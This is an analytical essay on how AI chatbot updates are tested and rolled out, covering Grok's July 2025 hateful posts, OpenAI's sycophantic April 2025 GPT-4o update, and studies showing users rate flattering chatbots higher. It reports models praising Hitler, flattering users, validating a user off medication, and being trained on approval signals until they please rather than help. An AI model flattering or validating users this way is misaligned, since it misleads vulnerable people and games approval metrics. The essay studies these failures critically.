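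The senators and representatives wrote that Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour. At that rate, a canary with 1% of the traffic would have produced it about once an hour. Detecting that would require an accurate content classifier, a program that labels text as hateful or harmless. Suppose the canary wrote 500 replies an hour. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless replies would raise five false alarms an hour, and one more flag would not stand out. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000, it would raise a false alarm about once in 20 hours, and three flags in a morning would be a clear warning. Grok's other offensive posts would have added to the count, so a good classifier would probably have flagged the update within hours, and sooner with 5% of the traffic.

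xAI apparently had the means to build such a check. On the evening of July 8, it said it had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posted on X. A filter that can block a post can also count how many it blocks in each version.

Engagement counts might have made the change look like an improvement if a dashboard treated more posts tagging @grok as a good sign. One of the passages told Grok to be engaging, and many people went to the bot to see what it would say next. xAI cited "increased abusive usage" as its reason for switching the bot off.

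A 1% canary would have cut the number of offensive posts much more than the number of people who read them, because a single post on X can reach millions through screenshots, while only one person sees a bad reply in a private chat. The two versions could also have affected each other. If the canary wrote something hateful in a thread and a user assigned to the old version then tagged @grok there, the old version would have had the hateful post in its input. To prevent this, the trial would have had to assign whole threads to one version.

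People on X still found the fault, so the full release in effect served as the trial. Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) reports that users pointed out Grok's praise for Hitler and violent depictions of sexual assault, and that the Anti-Defamation League ran its own brief test. xAI thanked "the millions of users on X" for helping it find faults quickly, in a post quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025).

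Even after xAI saw the replies in the morning, the bot kept running for at least three more hours. In Google's canary process, a failed check pauses the release even if no one knows the cause yet.

### Review, limited exposure and measurement

People who recommend a careful rollout often have three safeguards in mind: reading or testing the change before release, limiting how many users are exposed to it, and measuring its effects during that limited exposure.

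Companies can have any of these without the others. A strict review would have stopped the February instruction, which a canary would probably have missed. Review was less suited to the July update, because a reviewer reading the public prompt would not have seen text that other code added later. To catch that text, the reviewer would have had to check the model's complete input or its replies.

xAI's promises after the May incident covered review and measurement. The company said it would publish its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and add checks so that employees could not change them without review. It would also set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems missed, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. It did not promise to try changes on a small group.

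The July update tested these promises less than eight weeks later. It went live late in the evening, and xAI said it first noticed bad replies the following morning. Either the team was not yet working at night or it took hours to notice. The published prompts misled outsiders because they lacked the lines that xAI blamed. Willison called the manual process for updating them clearly inadequate and suggested that xAI publish each new prompt automatically. In April 2026, he wrote that Anthropic was the only major AI lab publishing the system prompts of its chat products, so xAI either had stopped publishing its prompts or was no longer doing so in a way he counted.

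After July, xAI said that it had deleted the old instructions, tested the bot on simulations of the threads that had triggered the behavior, and added "observability systems and pre-release processes". These could include a canary, but xAI gave no details. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) commits the company to a full assessment of systemic risks at least once a year, with smaller evaluations possible at certain trigger points. A yearly assessment is too infrequent to catch a prompt edit that causes harm within hours.

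Some faults come from outside a release. Within a week of the July incident, xAI found that the newly released Grok 4, when asked its surname, searched the internet and picked up the "MechaHitler" meme. If both versions searched the web, a canary started after the meme had spread would have shown no difference between them, because both would have had the same fault.

### When the owner wants the change

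After a canary release reveals a difference in behavior, someone has to decide whether it is a defect, and in Grok's case that person could have been the one who asked for the change.

The New York Times put the same political questions to Grok under successive versions of its prompt. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" over one answer and promised to fix it. After the July 6 prompt change, Grok answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents since 2016. By July 11, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially on government and the economy. Its answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left.

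The Decoder had found a quieter change in April. When asked who spread the most misinformation on X, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump but said the question was hard to settle. The answer stayed the same when the reporter rephrased the question, which suggested a deliberate change. In February, xAI had said that an instruction with a similar effect was a mistake. A canary release that compared answers to this question would have detected both changes, but xAI might have stopped the one in February and approved the one in April.

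Critics can reasonably call such changes regressions if they make the answers less accurate. But a company that wants the changes can set its thresholds to allow them, or treat movement in the intended direction as success. The Times detected the shift without access to xAI's release process, by asking the same set of questions again after each update.

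## GPT-4o in April 2025: the live test that approved a flattering model

Musk may have wanted some of the changes in Grok's answers, but OpenAI did not want GPT-4o to flatter people. Its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, said that an assistant should be helpful rather than flattering or always agreeable, a line Fortune quoted during the incident. In April 2025, OpenAI nevertheless released an update that flattered people lavishly. It had first tried the update on a small group of users, and they had liked it.

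OpenAI published a detailed account of the release on May 2, 2025, a few days after withdrawing the update. In November, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) published another in The New York Times, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of them anonymous. The accounts mostly agree, but they conflict on how clearly staff had recognized the problem before launch.

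### What went into the update

According to OpenAI, the company had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each one, engineers tested many small adjustments separately, then combined them into a single model. The April update combined changes that had each looked beneficial on their own and were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data.

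One of the changes added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also found that memory sometimes made the flattery worse, but had no evidence that it did so in general.

An example with invented numbers shows how an extra reward can change which answer scores higher. Suppose the primary signal gives a blunt, accurate answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give them 0.3 and 0.9. If the user ratings make up a tenth of the total reward, the blunt answer scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.63. If they make up four tenths, the flattering answer does, by 0.72 to 0.60. The two answers tie when the ratings make up a quarter of the reward. Several small changes could together put the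 flattering answer ahead, even if none of them would do so alone.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler explanation. They report that the teams that examined the update concluded they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked.

### The review before launch

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers had made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI described the rest of its review in four parts.

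OpenAI first ran offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of prompts. These covered math, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good, including those for behavior. None of the evaluations used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the company "definitely should have had tests for sycophancy".

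Experienced model designers then talked with the new version to judge whether it seemed helpful and respectful. OpenAI calls these sessions "vibe checks" and uses them to catch problems that automated tests and A/B tests might miss. Some of the testers said the update felt slightly off.

Failing a safety evaluation could block a launch, but these evaluations mostly tested for direct harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also had some tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track overall progress than to block releases. A reply that praised an ordinary person's bad business plan would have passed these checks.

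The last part was a small A/B test, in which OpenAI compared versions on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. OpenAI said that the people who tried the new model seemed to like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that the test included several candidates and that the standout was a version known internally as HH. According to four employees, users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to return to it daily. Neither account gives the number of users, the length of the test or the size of HH's lead.

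The test was in effect a canary release, but it lacked any metric like the "sincerity" that Lee later suggested tracking.

### What the testers said

OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and that some expert testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, warned more specifically that HH tried too hard to prolong conversations and affirmed users in exaggerated terms. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

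The two accounts may be compatible. Staff could have discussed sycophancy on Slack without recording it in the formal review, and managers could have summarized a complaint about gushing as "tone and style". But whether testers identified the sycophancy affects how much measurement is to blame. If they felt only a vague unease, OpenAI lacked a clear description of the fault, but if they had named it, the company could have spent a day counting flattering answers before it decided.

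The order of events is also uncertain. OpenAI lists the vibe checks before the A/B test, while Hill and Valentino-DeVries place Model Behavior's check after HH had won. If their order is right, the testers were objecting to a version that already had favorable test results.

OpenAI said it had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", and that it launched because of positive signals from users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that "performance metrics won out over vibes". Neither account names who made the decision. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written by four former technology officials at US agencies, asks who authorized the release and what score the update needed to pass.

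### From rollout to rollback

The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's account.

- **Thursday, April 24:** OpenAI began the rollout.
- **Friday, April 25:** The rollout reached everyone. In OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company described subtle changes that made GPT-4o "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes".
- **Saturday and Sunday:** Staff monitored early use and internal signals, including user feedback. By Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery.
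- **Monday, April 28:** OpenAI began returning users to the previous version. This took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.
- **Tuesday, April 29:** Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the rollback was complete for free users and would hopefully reach paying users later that day, Fortune reported.

Some of ChatGPT's replies from those days were silly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention a user who jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe" and was told the idea had potential. Other replies were dangerous, including one that Georgetown Law cites to a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT said it was proud of the user for "speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully". OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

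OpenAI did not say which signal made the problem clear by Sunday. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe immediate complaints from OpenAI's most vocal users, so public criticism was probably the main signal. The company may also have seen something in its own data that the smaller test had not shown.

Users liked HH in the trial, but those who ridiculed it a few days later may have been different people making a different judgment. A user in an A/B test usually sees one compliment and may well believe it. Once thousands of people post screenshots, everyone can see that the chatbot calls them all brilliant. The users who complain on X may also have higher standards, or less patience, than the average person who rates a response with a thumbs up or down.

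### Training and testing on the same signal

OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks both as a reward in training and as a measure of success in the A/B test. A grocer has the same problem if he fills bags of flour on a scale that reads 100 grams too heavy, then checks them on the same scale. Each bag that reads one kilogram holds only 900 grams, but every bag passes, however many he checks.

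Training made GPT-4o more flattering because users rewarded flattery. The A/B test also used user approval to measure quality, so the flattery counted as an improvement.

The overlap between training and evaluation probably went beyond thumbs ratings. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reposts a Wall Street Journal article in which people who had worked on GPT-4o described a method called "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and engineers trained the model on their choices. OpenAI used similar comparisons to calculate an internal score called the "win rate". One of these people said that training a model to share users' preferences makes it possible to "max out the score". Some staff had warned that relying too much on such signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using them for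 later updates. The article does not mention HH, so we cannot tell from it how much of HH's training came from these comparisons.

The same people said that versions of GPT-4o given a lot of this training improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. These versions did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. The gap could mean that the training had improved qualities that science tests don't measure, such as clarity. It could also have been an early sign that the model was getting better at pleasing people without becoming more capable.

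Choosing among several candidates adds to the problem. Suppose one candidate gains two points of approval from better answers, while another gains one point from better answers and three from flattery. The second wins the A/B test by four points to two, even though its answers improved less.

Return rates could have provided a separate check, since OpenAI did not list them among its training rewards. Hannah Wong, a spokesperson, told the Times that the company tracks whether people return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. That is a fair assumption for many products, but flattery can also bring people back. OpenAI already had reason to be cautious. In the fall of 2024, its researchers and a team at MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, the people who used the chatbot most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Their troubles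 may have caused the heavy use rather than resulted from it, but either way, heavy use was poor evidence that the product was doing them good.

### Whether a slower rollout would have helped

Once the rollout began, OpenAI went from a small test to all users in at most about two days. If it had instead given HH to 1% of users, then 5%, then 25%, spending a week at each stage and watching the same measures, HH would presumably have won at every stage.

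A larger sample would have made the company more confident that users preferred the new version, but it would not have shown whether they preferred it for better advice or nicer compliments. If users prefer the new version in 54% of comparisons, the random error (one standard error) is about 0.5 percentage points with 10,000 comparisons and about 0.05 points with a million.

One way extra time could have changed the outcome is by letting people grow tired of the praise. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement published the week of the rollback, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. A soak period of several weeks would have been a reasonable way to measure long-term satisfaction.

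Satisfaction probably would not have fallen enough, though. Some users remained devoted to GPT-4o for months, even though many people considered it sycophantic. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users objected that the company brought it back for paying subscribers. By early 2026, more than 20,000 people had signed petitions over its final withdrawal, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima. These devoted users were a small minority, and they were attached to other versions of GPT-4o, not to HH.

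Public complaints are the better argument for a slower rollout. OpenAI said at the time that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so a 5% stage would have reached about 25 million of them. That is enough people to post many screenshots on social media, and a week at that stage might have revealed the problem while most users still had the old version. But the extra time would have helped only if OpenAI had also started watching for these complaints and treated them as evidence against its favorable metrics.

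### The control was flattering too

HH's predecessor, which staff called GG, had been in ChatGPT since March 27. OpenAI probably judged HH against GG, since GG was the default until HH replaced it. OpenAI later restored GG.

Users had complained about it too. eWeek's *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem* links the March 27 update to complaints about relentless cheerfulness, including Reddit threads with thousands of upvotes. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's 'Annoying' Personality Is About to Change, According to CEO Sam Altman* quotes Craig Weiss, who called ChatGPT "the biggest suckup I've ever met" in a post on April 18, a week before HH's release. Weiss could have been one of the few people testing HH, but a test that small would not explain complaints on the scale of the Reddit threads.

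Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among those updates. They report that OpenAI returned to GG anyway because going back further would have lost gains in math, science and coding. The Journal's reporters also found that the model remained sycophantic after the rollback.

GG had also done well with the public. Willison (2025) noted in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT* that it reached second place on LM Arena as it was released. Preference had guided earlier updates as well. In August 2024, OpenAI announced a version of GPT-4o that users tended to prefer, but admitted it could not say exactly how the answers differed. In January 2025, it announced that the model had become "a bit more enthusiastic" with emojis.

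If several updates each add a little flattery, comparing each version only with the one before it can miss the total increase. Suppose 5% of answers are flattering at the start, and each of five updates adds three percentage points. A company that tolerates increases of up to four points per update would approve all five, although the share of flattering answers would have quadrupled to 20%.

That is an illustration, because nobody has published measurements of how sycophantic each version was. But it explains why a rollback doesn't always fix the problem, since it returns users to the control version with whatever faults that version has. Georgetown Law quotes Stanford researcher Sanmi Koyejo, who told Fortune that fully addressing sycophancy would require substantial changes to how developers train models.

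Google's advice to check absolute standards as well as differences would help here. A company could keep an old version as a fixed reference, or set a maximum share of flattering answers for every release. Either method would have shown whether GG was already too flattering to serve as a baseline.

### The case that the process nearly worked

OpenAI's quick response supports a more favorable reading of the incident. The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025) praised the company for recognizing a complaint on a Friday and releasing a first fix by Sunday. Few manufacturers could replace a faulty product for hundreds of millions of customers within a week, but OpenAI could because it had kept the earlier model.

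OpenAI then published an unusually frank explanation. Willison compared it to a good report on a service outage, "except here the incident in question was an AI personality bug". He thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks. On this reading, OpenAI had the information it needed before launch and could have avoided the incident with a better decision rule.

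The testers' objection does show that people could detect the fault before release without new technology. But it doesn't show that the live A/B test worked, because their warning came from talking with the model, and the test results counted against it.

It is also easier to trust the testers in hindsight. If they felt uneasy about most updates, OpenAI would have had some reason to discount their unease about this one. The company has not said how often its vibe checks produced such warnings or how often the warnings were justified. Letting a single uneasy tester stop any launch would probably block many good updates.

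OpenAI reversed the update, HH, quickly, but only after it had reached everyone. Returning to the previous version, GG, did not end the concern about sycophancy. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, many of them in the spring and summer of 2025. Those cases cannot be blamed on HH, which was available to everyone for only a few days, and OpenAI and others dispute how far chatbots cause such crises.

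A less famous incident supports the optimists better. On June 6, 2025, OpenAI announced that it was withdrawing an update to another model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it. Engineers had meant to improve the length of its replies, but automated monitoring detected an increase in "content flags". OpenAI did not explain what the flags covered. Still, the company was tracking the right measure, and an increase was enough for it to reverse the update without a public outcry.

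### What a measure of sycophancy would have changed

OpenAI could have added such a count to the A/B test by drawing a random sample of answers from each version and having a model judge (a language model used to label other models' output) mark the ones that praised or agreed with the user without good reason. It could then have compared the prevalence of sycophancy in the two groups, as it later did for GPT-5.

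The difference would have been easy to detect statistically. Suppose the judge marked 4% of GG's answers and 6% of HH's as flattering. With 10,000 answers from each, the standard error of the difference is about 0.3 percentage points, so a two-point gap is far too large to be due to chance. The real gap may have been much larger, because HH's flattery was so obvious to the public.

Deciding what to count would have been harder. OpenAI had written in the Model Spec that the facts in an answer should not change with how a user phrases a question. Engineers can test this by asking the same question twice, once neutrally and once with the user's opinion attached. HH might have passed that test on questions about history or chemistry while still praising the cereal cafe. A useful measure would also have to cover praise for plans and validation of anger or delusions, and human and model judges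 can disagree about how much of either is excessive. A model judge trained on people's preferences might also rate flattery too highly, so staff would need to check a sample of its labels.

Adler raised the same difficulty when he asked what tests for sycophancy would have shown if OpenAI had run them. A reasonable test would most likely have detected some sycophancy in HH, since ordinary users noticed it so quickly.

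Measuring how often users preferred flattering answers would have strengthened the testers' position. They could have argued that HH was winning because it flattered people, and anyone in the meeting could have checked that claim against the data. Their concern would at least have been harder to dismiss as subjective.

It might not have stopped the launch, however. After the rollback, OpenAI knew that people found GG sycophantic too, but kept it for its gains in math, science and coding. That decision was different because the company was choosing in a hurry between two imperfect versions, but it shows that OpenAI could accept some sycophancy in return for other improvements. A measure needs a limit, agreed before the results arrive, beyond which the update is rejected regardless of any gains in approval or ability.

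### OpenAI's promises and what followed

In its May 2 account, OpenAI promised several changes to its release process:

- It would formally treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It would act on indirect measurements or qualitative signals "even when metrics like A/B testing look good".
- It would add sycophancy evaluations to the release process, and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests.
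- It would give more weight to hands-on testing.
- For some updates, it would add an "alpha" phase in which interested users could try a model and give direct feedback before launch.
- It would test more thoroughly whether models followed the Model Spec.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

Georgetown Law wrote in July 2025 that outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had carried out its corrective actions, because the company had published only general summaries and had not arranged for independent verification. More evidence has appeared since then, mostly from OpenAI.

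The clearest progress has been in testing. OpenAI published sycophancy figures for GPT-5 in August 2025. In October, it added test prompts on emotional reliance and mental health to its baseline safety checks, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. By March 2026, it was also simulating long conversations on these subjects, with a simulated user who responds to the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) explains that such conversations can reveal problems that appear only over many exchanges. Neither that card nor the list of evaluations in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers an August update, includes a sycophancy score. OpenAI may still measure sycophancy privately.

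OpenAI's record of announcing limitations is mixed. In June 2025, it warned that an update to ChatGPT's voice mode could slightly reduce audio quality. It has since announced many changes in tone, but the release notes for several of them in 2026 list no limitations. Through August 2026, the notes also contain no mention of an opt-in alpha phase. In March 2026, less than two weeks after announcing GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI updated the model to reduce teaser-style phrases such as "You'll never believe…". Teasers, like flattery, can keep people chatting without helping them, and OpenAI again addressed the problem after release.

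OpenAI told the Journal that it had adjusted its training so that user feedback would not have too much influence. But the commercial incentive to please users, which favored HH, remains. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In December, Altman called for "better use of user signals" and said the company should be at the top of rankings like LM Arena. According to the Journal, he believed that OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of this approach, and he may have been right.

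OpenAI's most important promise was to let qualitative warnings block a launch, but there is no public example of it holding back a chatbot update because of the model's personality. In September 2026, OpenAI described an alignment evaluation that could stop GPT-6 Astra from being used internally, so some behavior tests can now block a model before staff use it. That evaluation was part of OpenAI's protection against harmful actions by a very capable model, not against an overly agreeable tone.

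The August 2026 update helps show how OpenAI now weighs conflicting evidence about a chatbot. In simulated conversations about self-harm, designed to be difficult, GPT-5.6 Sol broke OpenAI's safety policies in 9.9% of replies, up from 3.3% for the previous default model. OpenAI released it anyway because its live experiments had shown no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. As in April 2025, OpenAI gave a favorable live test more weight than a warning from another source. This time, OpenAI had at least checked for the harm in question during the live test, and it said it would keep monitoring and investigate why the two results differed.

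## When users prefer the worse version: what experiments show

OpenAI's live test in April 2025 favored the more flattering model. That result could have been specific to that model or that group of users, but experiments by Microsoft, Anthropic and several universities suggest it wasn't, although users don't always want more flattery. A metric sometimes rises because users are struggling, and sometimes because they are pleased with an answer that serves them badly. The second problem is much harder to correct.

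### The bug that raised Bing's revenue

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an A/B test on Microsoft's Bing search engine in which a bug gave some users very poor search results. On average, those users made over 10% more distinct queries than the control group and brought in over 30% more revenue.

Two of Microsoft's main goals for Bing were a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search. Short-term tests were a poor guide to both, because they would have favored worse search results. People who can't find an answer search again, and they click on more ads because the ads look relatively useful next to bad results.

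To find a better measure, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of distinct queries in a month into three factors:

queries = users × (sessions per user) × (queries per session)

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The number of users isn't useful for judging a test, because the company decides how many people get each version. Queries per session is ambiguous, because it falls both when people find an answer sooner and when they give up. That leaves sessions per user, which should rise if satisfied people come back more often. Microsoft made sessions per user a key part of its overall measure for judging Bing experiments.

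Suppose each person in the control group has ten sessions a month with two queries per session, or 20 queries in total. With the bug, each person has nine sessions with 2.5 queries per session, or 22.5 in total. The query count rises by 12.5% even though people come back less often.

However, sessions per user is a good measure only if people return to whatever serves them best. Someone searching for a plumber's phone number knows whether she found it, but someone who asks a chatbot whether he was right to stop speaking to his sister can't easily check the answer, and he may return because it agreed with him. OpenAI's flattering update did better on both approval and daily return, so it probably would have passed a test on Bing's improved measure too.

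### Rating a chatbot that takes one's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied personal questions of this kind in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They published an expanded version in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), with three experiments instead of two.

The researchers first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On 3,027 requests for general advice, people endorsed the user's action in 39% of their answers, and the models did so 48 percentage points more often on average. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. The models also endorsed 47% of the actions in a set of statements about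 deceit, irresponsibility and other harmful behavior.

The paper's headline figure is that models affirm users 49% more often than people do. This seems to be the average of those three numbers, so it is better read as percentage points than as a ratio. The human rate for the Reddit posts was zero because of how the researchers chose the posts. They also left out answers that didn't clearly endorse or reject the action, which removed most of the answers to the general questions. The models clearly tend to take the user's side, but the exact size of that tendency depends on these choices.

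In two of the experiments, with a total of 1,605 participants, people imagined they had written one of four such Reddit posts. They read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or agreed with the forum that they were in the wrong, and then wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who read the critical reply, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who read the affirming one.

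In the remaining experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed GPT-4o to treat the person's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as the opposite. People who talked to the affirming chatbot were more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

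Participants who used the affirming version nevertheless rated its answers 9% higher for quality than the other group did. They also trusted it 8% to 9% more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. The affirming version would have won an A/B test that used these measures.

Participants also described the affirming chatbot as "objective" or "fair" about as often as the disapproving one, so adding a question about objectivity to a user survey wouldn't solve the problem.

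The main weakness of these experiments is that they compared the affirming chatbot with one that disapproved of the user, and most people would rather not have a machine tell them that they behaved unjustifiably. A company choosing between two releases would rarely have such a harsh alternative. Nobody knew who was at fault in the live conversations, so the disapproving chatbot may also have sometimes given the worse advice. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and explain that people often took "neutral" answers as approval.

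### Neutral and already flattering alternatives

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral chatbot. Cheng and Lee were also on this team, so the study was not a fully independent check. The researchers again used GPT-4o, and they made the neutral version by using a second model pass to remove any remaining praise or validation.

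In one experiment, 500 people described a personal problem and discussed it briefly with three unlabeled chatbots: one that affirmed them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the affirming one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those people tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

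A larger study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Some used no chatbot, while the rest had 12 conversations about personal matters with one of the three versions. People continued to rate the affirming chatbot as more helpful than the neutral one. They also increasingly felt that it understood them, even though it remembered nothing between conversations. Novelty therefore probably does not explain its popularity.

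In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) report the opposite result from a very different experiment. They recruited 1,510 people and gave each ten tasks from a set of 30, such as investing money, estimating a tax bill or sharing money with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning and then, in most tasks, talked to a chatbot for a few minutes before deciding. One version of the chatbot was about as sycophantic as ordinary commercial models, and 62% of the considerations it raised favored the user's leaning. The researchers told the other version to make people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons.

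The extra sycophancy made people rate the chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable. They were also slightly less willing to use it again, although the evidence for this was weaker. The researchers acted on the answers about using it again for a randomly chosen 1% of participants, so those answers could have real consequences.

This comparison is closer to a product release than the others are, because the control was already flattering. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already provide about as much validation as users want. But in its live test, GPT-4o's April update beat a version that many users already found too flattering. The update may have won partly for other reasons, such as better memory. The subject probably matters too, since people are more likely to have their pride at stake when they ask whether they treated a friend badly than when they ask for a tax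 estimate.

The experiment also suggests that a chatbot can flatter people and still tell them something useful, so its tone is a poor guide to the quality of its advice. Compared with having no chatbot, talking to the ordinary version brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, and improved accuracy on tasks with a correct answer by 0.12 standard deviations. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% had expected AI advice to push people further apart.

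### Thumbs up in real conversations

Paid volunteers may behave differently from people who bring a problem to a chatbot on their own. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated tool to analyze 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude without reading them individually. They looked for signs that a conversation could disempower the user, which they defined in three ways:

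- **Reality distortion:** the user comes to believe something false, for example because Claude confirms a theory about a conspiracy against them.
- **Value judgment distortion:** the user takes over a moral judgment that isn't really their own, such as Claude's verdict that a partner is "toxic".
- **Action distortion:** the user does something that conflicts with their values, such as sending a message that Claude wrote for them and that they would not have written.

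Severe cases were rare. Anthropic's summary of the research reports them in about one in 1,300 conversations for reality distortion, one in 2,100 for value judgments and one in 6,000 for actions. These figures count conversations that could have such effects, because the researchers usually couldn't see what people did afterward.

Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions, each marked by users with a thumbs up or thumbs down, to see how users rated such conversations. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions had a higher share of thumbs up than the sample as a whole. The researchers report consistent patterns across subjects, so people rating personal conversations more generously than coding help doesn't fully explain the difference.

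People who click these buttons may not be typical users, and the researchers couldn't know how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. The ratings are still the closest public evidence to what a company would see on its own dashboard, and they are consistent with the experiments on personal advice.

Ratings were different when the conversation showed signs that harm had already happened. The share of thumbs up fell well below average if users appeared to have acted against their values or adopted a judgment that wasn't theirs, but stayed above average if they appeared to have adopted a false belief. Users who now believe in a conspiracy think Claude helped them see the truth, so they don't blame it the way users who regret sending a message can.

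The team also tested a preference model, a program trained to predict which answers people will prefer and used to score a chatbot's answers during training. Developers had trained this one to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. Claude wrote 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, and for each prompt the team selected the answer the model scored highest. The selected answers were disempowering about as often as all the answers were. The model didn't favor disempowering answers the way users' ratings seemed to, but a company couldn't have relied on it to catch them either.

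### GPT-5 and the opposite error

If people like flattery, a company that reduces it may see its user metrics fall. OpenAI's experience with GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, suggests this can happen.

GPT-5 validated users less and pushed back more against delusions. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, and Stanford psychiatrists compared the two models. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave more specific advice, but missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. An MIT lab also found that GPT-5 did much better in simulated mental health crises.

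Many users were furious when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose author said that GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression and had a warmth that "felt... human". OpenAI released GPT-5 on a Thursday, and by Sunday Altman had said that GPT-4o would return. He wrote that people seemed more attached to particular models than to earlier kinds of technology.

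Users also complained about things other than warmth. OpenAI had removed the older models without warning, which disrupted some people's work routines, and others suspected that ChatGPT was now sending their questions to cheaper, weaker models. And 10,000 upvotes are weak evidence of the average preference of 700 million weekly users, most of whom never posted about it.

OpenAI's internal reaction in October is stronger evidence. Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, declared a "Code Orange", and said the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". OpenAI has not published the figures behind his view of the safer version, so outsiders can't tell whether use had fallen or just grown too slowly. But the people running ChatGPT evidently saw a safety improvement as a commercial problem. A canary release that stopped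 whenever return rates fell could have blocked a model like GPT-5 and kept GPT-4o in place.

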